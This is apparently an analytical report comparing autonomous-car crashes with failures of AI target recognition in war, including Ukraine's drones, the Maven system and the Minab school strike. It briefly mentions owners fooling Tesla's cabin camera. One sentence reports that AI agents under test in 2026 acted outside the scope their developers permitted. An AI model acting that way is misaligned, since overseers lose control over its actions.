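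Most of what the public knows about this accident comes from a report that Cruise commissioned. It consists of 109 pages by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly about who told regulators what, and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Koopman, 2024). Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. This matters more for assigning blame than for understanding the mechanics of the crash, but the redactions also limit how far outsiders can check the technical account.

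IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the taxi's software correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. The software then misclassified the taxi's own collision with her as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas the correct label would have led to an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to the software's failure to detect where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

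The part that recognises pedestrians was almost certainly learned, and it worked until the impact. It is unclear whether Cruise had trained or hand-written the part that classified the impact. Pulling over was probably a hand-written response, and it is sensible after most minor crashes, since a stopped car blocks traffic and other drivers may run into it. But just before the impact, the software had been tracking a person right in front of the car. A rule that kept the car still whenever the software lost track of a nearby pedestrian after an impact would have prevented the dragging, even though the impact was misclassified.

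For a weapon, the equivalent is a mistake about the effect of its first action. A system that wrongly recorded a hit as a miss might fire again, at people who had come to help. Patriot and Oko are poor analogies for this kind of error because their known errors came before the launch or the alarm.

Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise says this was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Public scrutiny was effective in the end, but regulators first had to find out what had happened. Retellings are a problem here, as in the Patriot cases. Luu, who published notes on the report,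 read five news stories about it and suspected that four of the writers had not read it.

### Tesla's drivers

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. That puts the driver in much the same position as a Patriot operator in automatic mode.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes that people had linked to Tesla's Autopilot. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) excludes 489 of them, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

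For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. This shows that having several seconds to react is not enough if the driver isn't watching. The figures don't show how often drivers supervise well, because drivers who brake in time don't appear in a set of crashes.

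The learned part of Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle or respond to it. The rules for checking the driver's attention were a separate weakness, since drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for staying engaged. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called it an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with few restrictions on use. Autopilot also switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust it by hand, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. These weaknesses in how Autopilot supervised and involved the driver don't depend on how Tesla trained its models, so they support the earlier conclusion that overtrust carries over from one kind of software to another.

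In one respect, the problem is worse for weapons than Tesla's record indicates. A driver who looks up can see a parked lorry, but a Patriot crew sees a jet only as a symbol on a screen. If the symbol is wrong, paying closer attention to the screen may not help.

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this had worked, listing 20 crashes after the update. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

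More recently, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars running red lights or entering opposing lanes, and several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. At least some of the cars appeared to stop completely for a red light and then drive through it. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this, so it is harder to supervise than a failure to respond to an obstacle that has been visible for ten seconds.

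Another inquiry deals with glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In other crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

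In March 2026, the agency upgraded this inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to step in. It also asked which conditions the software can't recognise, and buyers of a machine-learning weapon should ask the same.

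These crashes are good evidence about software that flags inputs a classifier can't handle, a safeguard people also propose for weapons. Poor visibility made it harder for the cars' systems to recognize vehicles, and the warning that should have compensated was missing or late. If recognition and warning depend on the same cameras, they are likely to fail together.

A more recent crash is weaker evidence. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed his account.

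Such failures are also becoming harder to divide between learned and written parts. According to *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), from the Tesla enthusiast site Teslarati, the latest version of FSD steers with an end-to-end model, in which one learned model goes more or less directly from camera images to driving commands. This design could remove faults like the one in the Tempe crash, where written code mishandled a label. But the NTSB could explain that crash because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each step, and an end-to-end model need not produce either. If weapons developers adopt this design, the Tempe crash will become a less useful guide to how weapons fail, and investigators may have less evidence to examine.

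### How good the records are

Car crashes are easier to study than the Patriot shootdowns, largely because the cars keep records. The NTSB could trace what Uber's software did in steps of a tenth of a second, whereas people still dispute why a Patriot missile hit the F/A-18. Companies also know roughly how far their cars have driven, so they can calculate crashes per mile.

However, the crash records are incomplete, which makes it hard to calculate a reliable crash rate. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and that only 18% of crashes in police reports involve an airbag. If Autopilot crashes are typical, Tesla might automatically receive data on fewer than one in five of them. Tesla also told the agency that it could not consistently identify FSD crashes because of limits in how it labelled its data. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened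 an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot who has advised NHTSA, argues that the failures of these cars have lessons for AI in other safety-critical uses. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she writes that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, and that learned models fail in ways that are hard to predict. Tempe strongly supports her first point. So does Patriot, whose broad missile criteria were also a programming decision, so this lesson applies to weapons even without machine learning. Her second point is specific to learned models, and Tesla's red-light incidents are a better example of it. Another kind of failure appeared in 2026, when AI agents under test acted outside the scope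 their developers had permitted, and neither cars nor air defences illustrate it.

The obvious counterargument to Cummings comes from published safety data. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found considerably fewer crashes with injuries. A system can evidently fail in strange ways and still be safer than the people it replaces. This is a good reason not to judge all learned software by the Tempe crash, which involved an early test car and an inattentive operator.

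But the study covers one company's cars in cities where they already operate, and its authors work for that company. It is also much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials, even 56.7 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below about five per 100 million. An army has far fewer trials and can't easily establish a human baseline.

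### What roads lack

Hardly anyone on the road is trying to make the car crash. The closest equivalent to an enemy is an owner who tricks the car's safeguards in order to sleep or use a phone. Digital Trends cites reports that owners have fooled Tesla's cabin camera with plastic dolls' heads, and Tesla's manual says the camera monitoring won't activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. If customers with no technical training can defeat a safeguard, an enemy with a budget and a strong motive probably can too. A car company's crash rate therefore underestimates how often a similar classifier would fail in war.

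The car cases also understate the risk from autonomous weapons, because roads are unusually familiar places and a weapon may have to work somewhere its owner has never been able to map. Uber's software would only start on a route the company had mapped in detail, and its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The accident still happened, because the map covered kerbs and buildings but the software made too little allowance for someone crossing between junctions.

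Plentiful data makes faults easier to find. When several Teslas ran the same red light in Joppa, investigators had a fault that seemed repeatable and knew where to look for it. An army that uses a weapon a few times a year may never see the same fault twice. Faults in learned weapons could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than faults in self-driving taxis.

The remaining difference is that a self-driving car can usually brake when its software can't interpret a situation. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA closed its inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low. Braking has risks, though. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's self-driving test cars had before Tempe, 25 involved another vehicle rear-ending them. The records don't show how many of those followed unnecessary braking, but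 Uber was worried enough about false alarms to add the one-second delay. Cruise's taxi could also have safely stayed where it had stopped, but its software produced the wrong response.

Whether a weapon has a fallback comparable to a car's braking depends on its job. A drone looking for trucks can hold its fire when its classifier is uncertain, and the worst result is usually a missed target. That is arguably safer than stopping on a busy road, so the car cases may overstate the risk for such a drone if its designers make holding fire the automatic response. But an air-defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile reach the people it is protecting. Neither firing nor holding fire is safe for that battery, and experience with cars offers little help in choosing between them.

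## Failures of learned target recognition in military use

Armed forces publish very little about how learned target recognition fails in war, which makes car crashes a more important substitute for that evidence. The public evidence comes from two quite different uses. Some drones carry a learned model that steers them to a target. Software at a headquarters can also recommend targets, and people then attack those targets with ordinary missiles. Official findings on either use are rare, so most of the evidence consists of press reports and claims by companies that sell the products.

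### Drones in Ukraine

The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the most common system, last-mile targeting. A pilot flies a small drone by video and selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier or a bunker. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards that object by itself. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle when it drives into shade. Newer ones use a neural network to recognise the vehicle as it passes through shadows or trees. Russia's Tyuvik drone also attacks by itself only after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

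The person therefore decides what the target is, and the model only has to keep finding it. That is much easier than the job Patriot's classifier had. It also limits what a hit rate can tell us:

| Reported result | What it measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From 10–20% to 70–80% | Successful attacks before and after adding autonomous navigation | Interviews with officials and makers |
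| From 20% to 80% | Hits by one brigade using a company's modules | Maker's claim |
| "Less than half" | Targets that automatic targeting can capture | Maker's estimate |

CSIS's 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the source of the first row, says that navigation makes success three to four times more likely. That fits a starting rate of 20%; reaching the same final rate from 10% would be a seven- or eightfold increase. The report also says that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, so some of the successes may be near misses.

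The second is from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the company that makes the modules. He calls the results preliminary, and The Kyiv Independent gives no number of flights. If the brigade had hit eight targets in ten flights, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate would be 44% to 97%. The best pilots may also have received the new modules first. No independent source appears to have published a measured hit rate.

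Ihor Matviyuk, whose company also builds semi-autonomous drones, gave the much lower estimate in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), and blamed camouflage. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because he seems to mean finding targets automatically, while the higher rates mostly concern reaching a target that a pilot has already found. If so, the difference suggests that pilots still do much of the difficult work.

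Users are less enthusiastic about AI targeting than manufacturers. A Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit tested it told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. One manufacturer told CSIS that its kit could hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h. The pilot may have tested a different product, and a speed limit measured on a smooth road would be weak evidence of how well the kit could hit a vehicle crossing rough ground.

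CSIS lists the main causes of failure as decoys, camouflage, jamming, bad visibility and crowded towns. During a demonstration in western Ukraine, light rain blurred one drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before eventually finding its target, a car. Unfamiliar inputs of these kinds also lower a network's accuracy in laboratory tests, so the field reports broadly confirm those tests, though they don't add reliable numbers. CSIS also says that AI can recognize decoys and camouflaged targets, but that the models need constant new battlefield data to stay accurate.

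Jamming caused a failure that looks more like Patriot's. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan where the enemy did little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications. The cause was an outdated assumption about the enemy, so a better classifier would not have helped.

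Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told The Kyiv Independent that the drones' software can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the training data, most of which came from cheap analogue cameras. Patriot had IFF to help identify friendly aircraft, but a soldier on foot normally carries no equivalent device. If such a drone selected human targets on its own, the risk of fratricide would probably be higher than Patriot's record suggests.

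So far, Ukraine has kept that decision with people. Its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million the country built that year. Bondar also suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

The best-known claim that a weapon went further comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts suggested that someone had programmed Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts explains that outsiders usually can't settle such disputes because they can't verify what the operator did before a strike. The Libyan case therefore remains an allegation, and even if the panel was right about the programming, we would not know from that alone whether the drones recognised their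 targets correctly.

### Maven's accuracy

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for attacking them.

Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software did worse than human analysts and that its accuracy fell further in poor conditions. Both are press reports rather than published test results. The software may have improved since, but the Pentagon does not seem to have released a newer figure.

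A single accuracy figure also leaves out how often a label is wrong. Suppose that the pictures contain 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles, and that the software finds 60 of the tanks:

| Other vehicles labelled as tanks | False tank labels | Share of tank labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 60 ÷ 64.5 = 93% |
| 5% | 45 | 60 ÷ 105 = 57% |

Both versions miss 40 tanks, so the army loses some targets. The second also lists 45 vehicles that aren't tanks, some of which could be ambulances. We can't tell from the reported 60% which version Maven resembles. The Air Force program that rated its own accuracy at 90% also hid its errors from users, and nobody has published how well Maven's confidence matches its accuracy.

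### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. A wall went up between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, says that an American intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

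The evidence about what happened next is of very uneven quality. Most of it comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as retold in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), add a different detail:

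| Statement | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| A US strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children | Official finding, by a UN fact-finding mission |
| Maven recommended the site for attack, using the outdated record | Press report (Bloomberg, in EconoTimes) |
| Some staff relied on Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence | Press report (Bloomberg, in Hindustan Times) |
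| The targeting platform did warn of old intelligence, and officials ignored the warnings | Press report (CNN, in The New Arab) |
| No evidence shows that the software was at fault | Maker's claim (Palantir) |

The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by early December.

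On this evidence, Minab was not a failure of learned target recognition. Nobody has reported that a model misclassified an image of the school as a base. The wrong label came from a database, and a hand-coded program using the same record would have recommended the same building. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people and the outdated data they had supplied. Those judgements came before the inquiry was complete, but later reports of an outdated record support them.

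The missing Mode 1 codes at the Patriot battery in 2003 are a closer parallel here than the Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado, because in both cases the right information existed but did not reach the system that needed it. Satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, and a learned model that compared old and new images might have flagged the site for an analyst.

People may also have trusted the software too much, but the two press accounts describe different mistakes. According to Bloomberg, staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence and were reassured when it gave no warning, an error of omission that resembles the Gettysburg crew's belief that IFF was working. According to CNN, people ignored the platform's warnings for "expediency", which is almost the opposite of automation bias. The accounts could both be true of different people or different parts of the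 software. Better alerts would help with the problem Bloomberg describes but would do little for the one CNN describes, where people needed more time or stricter orders to act on the alerts they already had.

Analysts had little time to recheck targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. If rechecking a site took an analyst two hours (an invented figure), rechecking 1,000 would take 250 eight-hour shifts. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the school.

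A Patriot crew has to hurry because a missile is coming. The building in Minab had been there for years, and the time pressure came from an order for an overwhelming attack at the start of the war. Air-defence accidents can therefore be a fair guide even to targeting work that could be done slowly, if commanders demand air-defence speed. Software that produces target lists quickly makes that demand easier to meet, whether or not it contains a learned model.

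### The 2026 dispute over reliability

Two days before the strike, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models without two restrictions. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

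He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

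The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary, called Amodei a liar who wanted to control the military personally. A senior official gave a more practical reason, saying that negotiating individual uses with the company was unworkable (The Decoder, *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models*, 2026).

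These replies are about who should decide, not whether the models are reliable enough. The department could reasonably argue that testing weapons is its own job, and Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. His claim about reliability is also hard to assess, since the statement contains no test results. The claim is somewhat more credible because a company has little commercial reason to criticize its own product, though Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect.

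The dispute has limited relevance to drones. Amodei was writing about large general models, whereas Ukrainian makers mostly train small ones that run on a cheap chip and recognise a few kinds of object. His restriction also would not have kept Anthropic's model, Claude, out of target planning. Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, while the New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In both accounts a person still approves the attack, so the weapon isn't fully autonomous in Amodei's sense.

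### Why errors leave few records

We know about the Tornado shootdown largely because it killed British airmen. The RAF could question people at the airmen's base, examine the aircraft's maintenance history and ask an ally what its missile battery had done. Aegis recorded the Iranian airliner's flight, and Uber's car recorded every label it gave Elaine Herzberg.

An attack drone usually destroys its computer when it explodes. Last-mile targeting also takes over when jamming has cut the video link, so the pilot may not see the seconds in which the model could switch to the wrong object. A second drone might film the explosion, but its video would show what the first one hit, not how the model had classified it. An enemy or outside investigator who recovered an unexploded drone would often find its software encrypted, since Ukrainian makers protect it from copying, according to CSIS.

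Some errors also look like successes. If a drone blows up an inflatable tank, the unit operating it may never learn that the target was fake.

The identity of the victims matters too. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a report of nearly 400 pages and November briefings for at least three of the families. The Army didn't publish that report either, and relatives complained of a lack of accountability, but they had someone to question. Investigators had sent their Minab findings to US Central Command by April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October, officials reportedly planned to withhold the inquiry until after the November elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian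 Kids*, 2026).

The Minab attack still left far more evidence than most attacks would, because the victims were children in a school with its own website. If a learned model mistook a farmer's truck in an empty field for a military one, the burnt truck might be the only evidence.

This makes a clean record hard to interpret. Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong target in a fraction *p* of its attacks, and that the public learns of a fraction *q* of those errors. If *n* attacks produce no known error, the usual 3/*n* bound applies only to errors that people hear about:

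> *p* × *q* < 3/*n*, so *p* < 3/(*n* × *q*)

If all 10,000 of the AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 had flown with no reported wrong targets, and every error came to light, the true error rate would be below 0.03%. But usable video might survive in only 30% of cases, reviewers might check 20% of those videos for errors, and 5% of the errors they find might become public. The chance that an error becomes public, *q*, would then be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003, and the true error rate could be as high as 10%. These three percentages are invented, but even much higher ones would leave a wide range of possible error rates.

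The public record appears to contain no confirmed case in which a force attacked its own aircraft or vehicle because a learned classifier mislabelled it. The record also doesn't show whether printed patterns have fooled a weapon in combat or whether a retrained model has made new mistakes there. Writers who want to illustrate such dangers have to invent examples. Colijn and Podar, for instance, imagine a weapon that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and attacks building sites and fireworks.

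Some of the missing evidence probably exists. Ukrainian companies need recent battlefield images to retrain their models, and images that the old model got wrong are especially useful. The companies and the defence ministry own these images, and they have good military reasons not to show an enemy where their software fails.
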